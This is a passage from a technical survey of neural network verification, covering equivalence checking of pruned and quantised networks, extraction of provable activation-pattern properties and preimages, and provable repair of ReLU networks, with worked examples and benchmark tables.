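VeryDiff, the tool from the 2024 paper by Teuber and colleagues, introduced a method that uses one zonotope for each network and a third for the gap between them. TwoSafe later adapted this method to global robustness. Each ReLU in a matching pair can be active, inactive or unstable, which gives nine combinations. The gap needs a new approximation in only three of them, where at least one ReLU is unstable and neither is inactive. When the bounds are too loose, VeryDiff splits an input range.

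The table compares five tools on equivalence within a tolerance, with a limit of two minutes per problem. The 306 ACAS Xu problems involve networks that lost 5% to 30% of their neurons, with a tolerance of 0.05. The 701 digit problems involve a network with two layers of 100 neurons that lost 5% of its neurons, with a tolerance of 1. These digit problems cover only small changes to every pixel of an image, or arbitrary changes to 15 to 24 selected pixels.

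| Tool | ACAS Xu, proved | ACAS Xu, counterexamples | Digits, proved | Digits, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| Path enumeration | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | – | – |

VeryDiff proved the most problems in both groups, but α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples for the digit network, probably because it starts with a strong attack. All the tools ran on a single processor core, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it normally uses graphics processors. In a separate comparison on a slightly different property, VeryDiff proved 169 ACAS Xu problems and NeuroDiff proved 121.

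To find out where difference tracking helps, Teuber and colleagues also ran a version of VeryDiff that drops the third zonotope and subtracts the two networks' separate zonotopes. The next table shows how many problems each version proved. The particle networks classify events from the Large Hadron Collider, and the rice networks distinguish two varieties of rice.

| Property | Networks | With difference tracking | Without |
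|---|---|---|---|
| Within a tolerance | ACAS Xu, pruned | 150 | 149 |
| Within a tolerance | Digits, pruned | 352 | 23 |
| Within a tolerance | Digits, pruned and retrained | 484 | 106 |
| Same class | Digits, pruned | 885 | 895 |
| Same class | Digits, pruned and retrained | 1,401 | 1,433 |
| Same class where f is confident | Particles, pruned and retrained | 77 | 73 |
| Same class where f is confident | Rice, pruned | 236 | 200 |
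| Same class where f is confident | Rice, pruned and retrained | 347 | 339 |

Difference tracking helps a lot in verifying equivalence within a tolerance on the digit networks, which have 784 inputs, but hardly at all on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. For Top-1 equivalence it hurts slightly, because it takes time that VeryDiff could spend on splitting the inputs.

The reason is the size of one class's lead over another, meaning the difference between their scores. Suppose the gap bounds guarantee that compression lowers this lead by at most 0.3. Top-1 equivalence covers every input for which the lead in f is at least 0, so the lead in g could be as low as −0.3, and the bound cannot rule out a change of class. If f must have a confidence of at least 0.9, its lead is at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The lead in g is then at least 1.9, and the class cannot change. Teuber and colleagues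 argue that the limitation for top-1 equivalence applies to difference tracking in general, not just to zonotopes.

As in TwoSafe, some inputs with lower confidence also meet the condition on the lead. With five classes, their confidence can be as low as 0.69 at δ = 0.9 and 0.96 at δ = 0.99.

Difference tracking helps most at moderate thresholds. In one case, VeryDiff used it to prove equivalence at δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without it, VeryDiff had covered only 19% of the input region after ten minutes, despite splitting the inputs four times as often. At thresholds very close to 1, few inputs remain, and the proof is often easy with or without difference tracking.

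Compressing the particle networks is realistic, because custom hardware at the collider must decide within strict time limits which events to keep. The networks have 16 inputs, five classes and two or four layers of 20 to 80 neurons. The input regions extend up to three standard deviations from the average, which makes them much larger than a small box around one data point. VeryDiff proved 77 of the 1,600 problems, found counterexamples in 1,427 and left 96 open, while α,β-CROWN proved 18. Many of the counterexamples are unsurprising, since pruning had cut the accuracy of some networks from about 75% to 35%.

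Difference tracking becomes less useful as the two networks' weights become more different. On the rice networks, the median speed-up was more than 100-fold when the total weight difference was below 20, and shrank as the difference grew. The speed-up was also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two. Teuber and colleagues suggest that developers who plan to verify equivalence should make their networks wider rather than deeper.

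### When the arithmetic changes as well

Many quantised networks calculate with integers and round the result of each layer as well as the weights. If the network rounds each result to the nearest multiple of a fixed step s, this adds an error of at most s/2 to the gap in each layer. The network cuts off results beyond the largest integer it can store, which can cause larger errors. In the example of ReLU(x) and ReLU(0.98x), storing the second output in steps of 0.05 raises the bound from 0.2 to 0.225.

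Rounding can also enlarge the gap between two values, which a ReLU never does. With a step of 0.05, the values 0.0249 and 0.0251 become 0 and 0.05, so a gap of 0.0002 grows to 0.05. The quantised network is a step function, which a verifier for ReLU networks cannot represent exactly. A mixed-integer program can, by using an integer k for each value a to be rounded, with s(k − ½) ≤ a ≤ s(k + ½), where s is the step.

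*QEBVerif* (2022) bounds the error that quantisation adds to the output. It has two versions, one using plain intervals and the other using symbolic expressions. Teuber and colleagues describe it as sound and complete for quantised networks but not directly applicable to the pruned and retrained networks in their tests. They also note that no available equivalence tool handles floating-point rounding rigorously, so they left quantised networks out of their evaluation. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) mentions a 2024 method by Huang and colleagues that compares quantised and floating-point networks by dividing the problem among machines in a computing cluster.

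### Reusing an old proof

A developer who only wants the new network to keep one particular property can transfer the old proof by bounding the difference between the two networks. If no score differs by more than τ between them in a region, and one network's margin is above 2τ throughout it, the other network predicts the same class there, by the same argument as for global robustness. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this rule in the opposite direction. It first verifies a pruned network, which takes fewer variables, and then transfers the result to the larger original.

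Incremental verification instead reuses steps from the original network's proof. The tool Ivan records the tree of case splits from verifying the original network and starts from it when verifying the updated one. Li and Li (2025) argue in *MUC-G4* that such a tree may not fit a pruned network, because pruning may have removed some of the neurons it splits on. Their method saves the reasons each case was impossible.

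An SMT solver rules out one combination of ReLU states after another, but often only a few of the states in a combination cause the contradiction. MUC-G4 removes the others one at a time until every remaining state is necessary, which leaves a minimal unsatisfiable core. The solver can then skip every other combination that contains the same core.

The earlier proof of y ≤ 0.6 for the two-ReLU example split only on the first ReLU, so it has two short cores, one with this ReLU inactive and one with it active. For a new network, MUC-G4 checks whether the old cores still lead to a contradiction. If quantisation changes the factor −2 to −1.9, both cores still do, and two linear programs complete the new proof. If pruning removes the second ReLU, the second core no longer does, so the solver searches that case again and finds the counterexample x = 1.

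If the original network violated the property, MUC-G4 starts with the combination of ReLU states that contained the old counterexample. It then checks combinations that the first search had not reached, beginning with the nearest.

| | Quantised ACAS Xu networks | Pruned digit networks |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 45, with 300 ReLUs each | 8, with 20 to 200 ReLUs each |
| Old cores that remained valid | At least 90% in every proof | 80–100% in 47.2% of proofs, below 20% in 16.7% |
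| Average speed-up | 14.1 times | 9.2 times |
| Previously unsolved problems now solved | 34.2% | 19.0% |

Li and Li conclude that proofs are easier to reuse after quantisation than after pruning. Quantisation changes every weight slightly, so most ReLUs remain active or inactive for the same network inputs. Pruning removes some of a neuron's incoming connections, which can change its state and make a core invalid. In three of the pruning problems, MUC-G4 was much slower than starting from scratch because the old cores misdirected the search.

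This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the compression method. All the quantised networks were for ACAS Xu and all the pruned ones were for digit recognition, so the number of inputs, the properties and the network sizes also differed. MUC-G4 treats quantisation as a change in the weights and does not model the rounding of intermediate results.

Li and Li measured the speed-ups against a basic solver they wrote themselves, so that the search strategies of existing verifiers would not affect the comparison. They acknowledge that its overall speed may be unsatisfactory. The best current tools solve every ACAS Xu problem in the yearly competition within a couple of minutes, so verifying a compressed ACAS Xu network from scratch with one of them may be quicker than reusing a proof in a slow solver. MUC-G4 could run on top of a faster verifier, but Li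 and Li did not test this.

### Similarity for most inputs

A proof of equivalence fails if the two networks' outputs differ by more than the tolerance on even one input. SimCert, a tool Li, Song and Li published in March 2026, relaxes this requirement. It treats two networks as similar at level γ if their outputs differ by at most ε on at least a fraction γ of the inputs in a region. Li and colleagues call γ a confidence level, but it is unrelated to a classifier's softmax confidence.

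SimCert first applies the layer rule for differences to obtain two linear functions of the input, one below the output difference and one above it. It then treats the inputs as independent random numbers and bounds the probability that these functions stay between −ε and ε. For this it uses Bernstein's inequality. If a random quantity has variance σ² and is never further than M from its mean, the probability that it exceeds the mean by t or more is at most

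exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

The earlier framework PROVEN uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of the quantity being bounded. Bernstein's inequality also depends on the variance, so it often gives a tighter bound for compression errors, which usually vary little.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with one input x, distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The output difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference is within the tolerance for at least 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's raises this to 23.6%. A direct calculation gives a much higher guarantee of 77.8%, because the upper function never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one stays above −0.5 for every x above −0.556. Direct calculation is harder with many inputs, so SimCert relies on a general inequality.

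SimCert compares a pruned network with the original by keeping each removed neuron in place with a constant value of 0. Paulsen and Wang described a similar technique in 2020, though Li and colleagues present theirs as an advance over earlier difference-tracking tools, which they consider restricted to networks with the same structure. Yet they use one of those tools, NeuroDiff, as their baseline for pruned networks.

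The largest test used a CIFAR-10 classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons. In each case, the tools computed how much the values of 30 randomly chosen pixels in a photograph could change while the two networks remained similar. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Share pruned | Tolerance ε | Radius for all inputs, NeuroDiff | Radius for 99.99%, PROVEN | Radius for 99.99%, SimCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
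| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Allowing exceptions for one input in 10,000 increased the radius by 9% to 20% compared with a proof for all inputs. The rows do not show how pruning affects similarity, because the tolerance rises with the share pruned.

SimCert's gain over PROVEN was larger on digit classifiers with 15 changeable pixels. At the 99.99% level, the average radius rose from 0.021 with PROVEN to 0.032 with SimCert for a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, and from 0.012 to 0.017 for one with four layers. Lowering the level to 5% increased SimCert's radius for the three-layer network to 0.153, but such a certificate allows the two networks to differ by more than the tolerance on up to 95% of inputs.

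SimCert's percentages describe random changes to a few pixels of one image, with each pixel changing independently. They don't measure shares of camera photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to change together. Like other statistical certificates, they also offer little protection against an attacker. A developer of a safety-critical system may therefore prefer to keep the proof for all inputs if giving it up would only make the radius 10% or 20% larger.

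## Extracting provable properties from a trained network

The proofs described so far start from a written requirement, but few tasks have one. Nobody can list the pixel values that make an image a handwritten 5, so developers train a network on examples. Researchers have therefore tried to find regularities in trained networks, state them precisely and prove them.

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues looked for statements of the form "if these neurons are active and those are inactive, the network predicts class c". Their method later became the tool Prophecy.

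### Activation patterns and input regions

An activation pattern lists some neurons and whether each is active or inactive. Gopinath and colleagues explain it with a small network whose first layer has two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

The second layer computes g₁ = ReLU(0.5h₁ − 0.2h₂) and g₂ = ReLU(−0.5h₁ + 0.1h₂), and the two class scores are g₁ − g₂ and g₂ − g₁.

The pattern in which h₁ is active and h₂ is inactive holds exactly when x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Each inequality defines a half-plane, and the two half-planes intersect in a wedge. Inside the wedge, h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0, so g₁ is positive and g₂ is 0. The network therefore assigns every input in the wedge to the first class.

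The same reasoning works for deeper networks. If a pattern fixes the state of every neuron in the first layer, the outputs of that layer are linear functions of the input. Each state in the second layer then adds another linear inequality on the input, and so on through the network. The inputs that satisfy all these inequalities form a convex region.

A pattern that skips the earlier layers can describe several separate regions of the input space. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5) is active for x below −0.5 and for x above 0.5, but not in between. Such patterns are harder to picture, but they usually match more inputs. On a digit classifier with ten layers of ten ReLUs, five of the 22 patterns that fixed all earlier layers matched only one or two training images, while patterns of six or seven neurons in a single later layer matched between 3,075 and 5,333.

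### Mining a pattern and proving it

Prophecy finds patterns in a single layer as follows:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record the state of each neuron in the layer and the predicted class.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the class from these states. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern.
3. Keep the patterns whose matching inputs all have the same class, starting with those that match the most inputs.
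4. Ask a verifier whether any input follows the pattern but gets a different class.
5. If the proof fails, add every neuron in the layer that had the same state for all the matching inputs, and try again. If that also fails, fix the whole layer to its states on one matching input. Discard the pattern if even this version fails.

Gopinath and colleagues applied this to one ACAS Xu network with 384,221 recorded inputs. Learning the patterns took about 45 seconds per layer. One pattern in the fifth layer matched about 109,000 inputs, all with the advisory "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved a strengthened version within five minutes. The version they later used in other proofs fixes 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, so it may cover far fewer unseen inputs than the original pattern. By adding the states of earlier layers, they also obtained 3,600 convex input regions, each of which took about a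 minute to prove.

To make such regions readable, they used linear programming to fit a box inside each one. In one box, the intruder is between 31,900 and 37,976 feet away, and the advisory is "clear of conflict". Experts on the system confirmed this was reasonable. But the box allows only one value for the intruder's heading and one for its speed, so it has no volume in the five-dimensional input space. Some boxes also came from patterns that Reluplex could not prove within 12 hours.

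*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) extended the patterns to thresholds other than zero. For a digit classifier, a rule for the digit 5 matched 78% of the 5s in the test set and no other digit, and Marabou proved it in 15 seconds. The proof covers only inputs whose pixels and neuron values stay within the ranges seen in the matching training images. The rule also uses a layer with ten neurons, apparently one for each digit's score. If so, it mostly restates that the score for 5 is high and the other scores are low. A rule for the digit 2 in the preceding layer was harder to prove. In 20 minutes, Marabou ruled out confusion with six of the nine other digits and timed out on the other three.

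### One pattern for a whole class

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) proposed activation patterns as an alternative to local robustness specifications, which cover boxes of inputs much narrower than the distance between two images of the same digit. Their patterns can include neurons from every layer and need no decision tree. A class's pattern includes a neuron as active if at least a share δ of the class's training images activate it, and as inactive if at most 1 − δ do. Lowering δ adds neurons and makes the pattern stricter.

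The table shows how many test images follow the pattern for the digit 1. The test set contains 1,135 images of this digit.

| δ | Images of 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every input that follows this pattern as a 1. The proof needs no reference image and covers 84% of the 1s in the test set. The 84% applies only to the digit 1, although Geng and colleagues give it for the whole dataset in their summary. Across all ten digits, 78% of test images follow their own digit's pattern. Geng and colleagues also proved that, at the same δ, no input can follow the patterns of two different digits.

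They then combined patterns with ordinary robustness checks. Seven images of digits had known counterexamples when each pixel could change by up to 0.05 of its range. When the check covered only changed images that follow the pattern for δ = 0.99, it succeeded for all seven, and for six of them even when pixels could change by up to 0.3. The counterexamples still exist, so the network is no more robust than before, but the new check excludes them because they do not follow the pattern.

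*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns with as few neurons as possible, because removing a neuron can enlarge the region the proof covers.

### Working backwards from an output condition

A user can also start with an output condition, rather than a pattern, and ask which inputs satisfy it. These inputs form the condition's preimage. For y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) with x between −1 and 1, the preimage of y ≥ 0.3 is the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. Larger networks can have too many linear pieces to compute the preimage exactly, so tools approximate it. An under-approximation contains only inputs that satisfy the condition, and an over-approximation contains every input that does and possibly others.

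Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, compute over-approximations with a method called INVPROP. It uses the output condition to tighten the bounds on the inputs and on every layer. In the example, y ≥ 0.3 makes 0.3 − y zero or negative, so for any γ ≥ 0,

x ≥ x + γ(0.3 − y).

A lower bound on the right-hand side over the whole domain is therefore also a lower bound on x in the preimage. The triangle relaxation gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2. With γ = 2, the right-hand side is at least x + 0.6 − (x + 1) = −0.4, so x ≥ −0.4. A similar calculation gives x ≤ 0.8. These narrower limits tighten the triangles, so a second round narrows the interval to between 0.05 and 0.725, and a third gives the exact interval from 0.3 to 0.7.

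Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on control problems, where the output condition is that a vehicle ends up in an obstacle. The preimage then contains the states to avoid. They also tested it on a classifier with an extra score for unfamiliar inputs, computing the region of inputs that the classifier classifies as familiar.

| Problem | Comparison method | INVPROP |
|---|---|---|
| Two-variable control, ten steps back | 4,021 times the true volume, 43 s | 1.46 times, 18 s |
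| Six-variable quadrotor, one step back | Volume 0.064, 662 s | Volume 0.0000249, 214 s |
| Familiar inputs of a classifier | 1.47 times the true volume, 1,562 s | 1.14 times, 12 s |

Kotha and colleagues describe the quadrotor result as 257 times smaller, but the two volumes differ by a factor of about 2,570. In the last row, INVPROP split the input space into four parts, while the comparison method, an exact MILP, had to enclose the whole region in one convex shape. Without the split, INVPROP's region was 4.39 times the true volume.

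INVPROP also ran on an object detector with 8,112 inputs and 167,000 neurons, but only to speed up local robustness checks. It raised the number of difficult problems proved from 48 to 54, out of 116. Kotha and colleagues expect INVPROP to work best with simple boxes when describing preimages with many inputs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, compute both kinds of approximation. If a linear function lies below y − 0.3 throughout a region, every input where that function is at least 0 belongs to the preimage. A linear function above y − 0.3 gives an over-approximation in the same way. The algorithm is:

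1. Compute linear bounds over the whole domain and use them to form a first approximation.
2. Estimate from random samples where the approximation differs most in volume from the true preimage.
3. Split that region, either along an input or by whether a ReLU is active.
4. Compute new bounds on both parts, adjust them to improve the volume, and repeat until the approximation is good enough.

The samples only guide the search, so every region is a valid approximation even if the estimates are poor. In the example, the first under-approximation is empty and the first over-approximation runs from −0.4 to 1. After cuts at 0 and 0.5, both are exact.

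Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs and 20 ReLUs and assigns a position in a square to one of four parking lots, each with an area of 1. Before any split, their over-approximation for the first lot has an area of about 1.39, and their under-approximation covers at most 64% of the lot.

An under-approximation can also prove a statement about proportions, such as that the network chooses the first parking lot for at least 90% of the positions in it. For images, PREMAP splits on ReLUs, choosing the neuron that divides the sampled inputs most evenly. On a digit task, a better way of using these splits improved precision by up to 58.6%.

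*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) gives up certainty to handle more complex problems. Its method, RF-ProVe, uses a technique based on random forests to learn a small number of regions. With high confidence, few inputs in these regions violate the condition, and the regions cover most of the preimage.

### Which features fix a prediction

A property can also explain a single prediction by identifying the features that guarantee it. In one ACAS Xu example from 2019, fixing the distance and the two angles guaranteed "clear of conflict", whatever the speeds of the two aircraft.

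Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, define such an explanation for an input x as a set S of features such that

class f(x′) = class f(x) for every x′ in Ω that agrees with x on S.

Here Ω is usually a small box around x, so the other features can vary only within that box. An explanation is minimal if removing any feature breaks the guarantee, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer features. Suppose a network approves an applicant who has either a high income or both savings and a guarantor. For someone with all three, income alone is a minimum explanation. Savings and a guarantor together form a minimal explanation, but not a minimum one.

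The basic algorithm fixes all features and then tries to free them one at a time. If a verifier proves that the class cannot change, the feature stays free; otherwise the algorithm fixes it again. A 28 by 28 image needs 784 checks, which would take more than two hours at ten seconds each. The final set of fixed features is minimal, but its size depends on the order of the checks. In the loan example, trying to free income first leaves two features fixed, and trying it last leaves one.

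*VeriX* (2022) and its successor VeriX+ use exact verifiers for these checks. VeriX+ saves time by testing groups of features together and dividing a group in half when the test fails. It cannot combine the results of separate tests, because two features may each be irrelevant alone but matter together. In the loan example, either income or savings can vary safely, but not both.

FAME frees many features at once using linear bounds. For each wrong class, it computes an upper bound on how far that class's score exceeds the correct class's score at x, and on how much freeing each feature could add to that difference. If the bound at x is −1 and four features could add 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the first three can vary together because they add at most 0.9, which keeps the bound below 0. Freeing as many features as possible is then a knapsack problem with one limit for each wrong class. FAME repeats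 this on smaller domains, tests the remaining features individually and can finish with an exact run of VeriX+.

Boumazouza and colleagues report that, on medium-sized and large networks, FAME produces smaller explanations than VeriX+ and runs faster. They also computed explanations for a residual network on CIFAR-10, for which exact methods are too slow. Because FAME's bounds are approximate, these explanations may include more features than necessary.

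### Provable but wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a mined property describes what the network does, which may not be what it should do. In 2019 Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a 1 that their network classified as a 2, extracted its pattern and computed a box of similar images with the same error. The rule "every image in this box is a 2" describes the network correctly but is false about the digits. Geng and colleagues likewise show a test image labelled 7 that follows a verified pattern for 1, although they consider the image ambiguous even to people.

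Prophecy can use labels to look for patterns that match only correctly classified training images, but the verifier can prove only which class the network predicts for unseen inputs, not that this class is correct. Someone who knows the task still has to judge the property, as the aviation experts did. This is feasible when the property describes five physical measurements, but much harder when it is a list of neurons or hundreds of pixel ranges.

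Requirements can also come from a source other than the network. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) presents SpecTRA, which derives them from existing algorithms for the same task in a computer system. People can check these requirements against their knowledge of the task and apply them to other networks, but the quality of the requirements is limited by the quality of the algorithms.

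The objection applies less to preimages when a person chooses the output condition. An engineer who marks an obstacle has specified which outcomes are unacceptable, and the preimage shows which states lead to them. Similarly, if a classifier treats inputs far from all its training data as familiar, the preimage reveals a fault.

Mined properties that describe wrong behaviour can still help developers find faults. The box around the misread 1 contains many more images that are misread in the same way, which developers can use to retrain or repair the network.

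### Splitting proofs and monitoring inputs

A mined pattern can also be an intermediate step in proving a hand-written requirement. To prove that every input in A gives an output in B, a verifier can show that every input in A follows a pattern σ, and that σ guarantees an output in B. The first proof needs only the layers up to σ, and the second can be reused for other requirements. If σ describes bad behaviour, the second proof fails, so a poor pattern wastes time but cannot lead to a false certificate.

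In 2019 this reduced the time to check one ACAS Xu requirement from 31 minutes to 7. A direct check of another with Reluplex had run for more than 12 hours. The pattern for that requirement covered only 5,276 of the 7,618 recorded inputs in the region, so Gopinath and colleagues divided the rest into parallel jobs, the longest of which took 2 hours and 10 minutes. These gains are relative to Reluplex, and the technique may be unnecessary with the much faster verifiers of 2026.

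Patterns can also save computation when a network is in use. If an input follows a pattern in an early layer, the system can return the pattern's class and skip the remaining layers. On a digit classifier, this saved 22% of the running time and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. Proved patterns would not lower accuracy, but the patterns in this test had only been checked on sample images.

For monitoring, a proof that the pattern leads to a particular prediction gives no new information, because the prediction is already known once the network has processed the input. A monitor has to estimate whether that prediction is likely to be correct, which is a statistical question. In the 2025 tests on digits, 80% of the test images that matched one rule for errors were misclassified, but the rule matched only 30% of all errors.

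The results were weaker for CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. Gopinath and colleagues extracted rules from 263,168 neuron values per image to predict whether CLIP would correctly distinguish cars from trucks. Their percentages imply a test set of 100 correct and 49 incorrect classifications. When the rule for correct classifications matched an image, CLIP was right 67% of the time, the same as its overall rate on the test set. The rule for errors matched 4 of the 49 misclassified images.

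## Provable repair

When a verifier finds a counterexample, the developer has to change the network so that the requirement holds. Retraining can take days, and the developer may no longer have the original data. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of corrected examples, is usually faster, but it may make the network less accurate on inputs it previously handled correctly. Neither method guarantees that the new network meets the requirement. Provable repair gives this guarantee, usually by solving an optimisation problem for the new weights.

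### Listed inputs and whole regions

Point repair starts from a finite list of inputs and the conditions that each output must meet. It guarantees nothing about inputs that are not on the list, even those very close to a listed one. Region repair requires the conditions to hold for every input in a region, such as all images between a clear picture and a foggy version of it.

A network that gives every input the same answer meets many requirements, so a useful repair must also keep its side effects small. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) measure these side effects as drawdown, the accuracy on unrelated inputs before the repair minus the accuracy after it. They limit drawdown indirectly, by looking for the smallest change in the weights.

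Suppose the last layer has the weights (1, −2) and no ReLU. One input reaches it as the features (1, 0) and another as (1, 1), so the outputs are 1 and −1. Both outputs must be at least 0.5. If a and b are the changes to the two weights, the conditions are

1 + a ≥ 0.5 and −1 + a + b ≥ 0.5.

The changes must therefore add up to at least 1.5. Adding 1.5 to the first weight gives the outputs 2.5 and 0.5, and adding 1.5 to the second gives 1 and 0.5. The two repairs are equally small, but only the change to the second weight keeps the first output the same. If size instead means the largest change to any single weight, the smallest repair adds 0.75 to both and moves the first output to 1.75. The smallest change to the weights is therefore not always the smallest change in behaviour. A developer who wants to preserve the first output has to add that as a condition.

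### Why earlier layers are harder

In the example, the outputs depend linearly on the weights, so a linear program finds the best repair. This no longer works if a ReLU follows the weights. In y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), let the constant 0.5 grow to 0.5 + t. At x = 0.6, the output is

0.6 − 2·ReLU(0.1 − t).

It rises from 0.4 to 0.6 as t grows from 0 to 0.1, then stays at 0.6. Changing the constant affects both the ReLU's output and the point at which the ReLU switches from inactive to active. With many ReLUs and inputs, a solver has to consider a huge number of these switches. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that repairing even a single layer is NP-hard.

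Region repair is harder still, because a repair tool must determine whether some weights exist for which no input violates the requirement, while a verifier only has to determine whether a violating input exists for fixed weights. Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, place the repair problem in the class Σ₂, which computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. They gave the problem directly to an SMT solver, with the weights as unknowns. The guarantee covers a whole region, but the method handled only networks with up to a few hundred parameters.

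### Separating activations from values

Sotoudeh and Thakur prevent a repair from switching ReLUs on or off by running two copies of the network. The activation copy keeps its original weights and determines which ReLUs are active. The value copy computes the output, but each of its ReLUs is active only when the matching ReLU in the activation copy is. A repair changes a single layer, and only in the value copy, so no ReLU switches and the output depends linearly on the change.

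In the example at x = 0.6, the second ReLU is active in the activation copy, so the value copy returns 0.6 − 2(0.1 − t) = 0.4 + 2t for every t. If the output must be 0.8, setting t = 0.2 achieves this, which no value of t could do in the ordinary network.

The algorithm for point repair is:

1. Make the two copies and choose a layer to repair.
2. For each listed input, compute how the output changes with each weight of that layer in the value copy.
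3. Write the conditions on the outputs as linear inequalities on the weight changes.
4. Find the smallest change that satisfies them all with a linear program.

If the program has no solution, no change to that layer of the value copy can meet the conditions, though a change to another layer might. The method also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, because the value copy can replace the function with its tangent at the activation copy's value.

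The repaired network is no longer an ordinary ReLU network, and its output can jump. In the example with t = 0.2, the output is 0.5 just left of x = 0.5 and 0.9 just right of it. A function has no Lipschitz constant around such a jump, so a repair can invalidate an earlier robustness certificate.

Two later methods avoid this decoupled design. REASSURE (Fu and Li, *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, 2022) adds a small patch network for the linear piece that contains the faulty input. The repair is guaranteed on that piece, and outputs away from it stay the same. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and colleagues, 2023) changes only the weights of the ordinary network and can guarantee a requirement over whole polytopes (regions with flat sides).

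### From points to lines and polygons

Fixed ReLU boundaries also make it possible to repair a region by checking finitely many inputs. Suppose the output of the two-ReLU example must not exceed 0.4 for any x from −1 to 1, but currently reaches 0.5. The network is linear from −1 to 0, from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. A line segment stays within a limit if both its ends do, so checking the four inputs −1, 0, 0.5 and 1 is enough. Sotoudeh and Thakur call these inputs key points.

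Let v₁ and v₂ be the output weights after repair; their current values are 1 and −2. The output is 0 at the first two key points, 0.5v₁ at x = 0.5 and v₁ + 0.5v₂ at x = 1. The smallest repair lowers v₁ to 0.8. This also lowers the output at x = 1 from 0 to −0.2, which may be unwanted. If the output must also stay nonnegative, the smallest repair is v₁ = 0.8 and v₂ = −1.6.

The same method works for polygons and higher-dimensional regions, where the key points are the corners of all the linear pieces inside the region. The main limit is the number of pieces, which typically grows like mⁿ for a network with m ReLUs and a region with n dimensions. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so mⁿ is 90,000 for two dimensions and about 2.4 trillion for all five input dimensions. Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the pieces only for lines and flat two-dimensional slices.

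A linear program also cannot express "or". Requirement 8 for ACAS Xu allows either of two advisories, so the repair required whichever of the two the faulty network already scored better at each key point. This is stricter than necessary, but any network that meets it also meets Requirement 8 on the slices.

### Side effects in three experiments

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with fine-tuning on three tasks. The first was to correct an image classifier with 727,626 parameters on 752 photographs that such networks often misclassify. The second was to make a digit classifier recognise every image on 100 lines, each running from a clear digit to a foggy one. The third was to repair an ACAS Xu network on ten two-dimensional slices. In the table, each range spans the results for two repaired layers or two fine-tuning settings, and changes are in percentage points.

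| Task | Drawdown, repair | Drawdown, fine-tuning | Gain on similar inputs, repair | Gain on similar inputs, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 752 photographs | 5.3 | 13.4–15.4 | – | – |
| 100 lines of foggy digits | 2.4–5.9 | 3.2–31.4 | 42.9–46.0 | 37.7–60.0 |
| Ten ACAS Xu slices | 0 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 96.0 |

The repairs generally did less damage, but the comparison does not entirely favour them. For the photographs, the table shows the best of the seven layers that could be repaired, chosen using the same 500 or so images that were used to measure the drawdown. Repairing that layer took about eight minutes, but trying all ten layers in turn took more than four hours. On the foggy digits, fine-tuning with the better setting recognised far more new foggy images at a similar drawdown. But it gave no guarantee for the lines, and another run with the worse setting got stuck and left the network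 barely better than guessing.

The ACAS Xu repair took 21 seconds and broke none of 5,466 previously correct decisions. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 known counterexamples outside the ten slices. The other 290 remained, so the repaired network still violates requirement 8 over its full five-dimensional region.

### Verify, add the counterexample, repeat

To cover regions with more dimensions, many tools alternate between a verifier and a training step:

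1. Find weights that satisfy the requirement on every counterexample collected so far and still perform well on the original task.
2. Run the verifier on the whole input set.
3. If it finds a counterexample, add it to the list and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

When the loop stops, the verifier has proved the requirement for the entire input set, which can be a small region or the whole domain. But the loop might never stop. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) studies when it is guaranteed to stop. The first four rows of the table assume that the verifier always returns the input with the worst violation.

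| Model | Input set | Is the loop certain to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, linear requirement | Bounded, with flat sides | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, linear requirement | Box | Yes |
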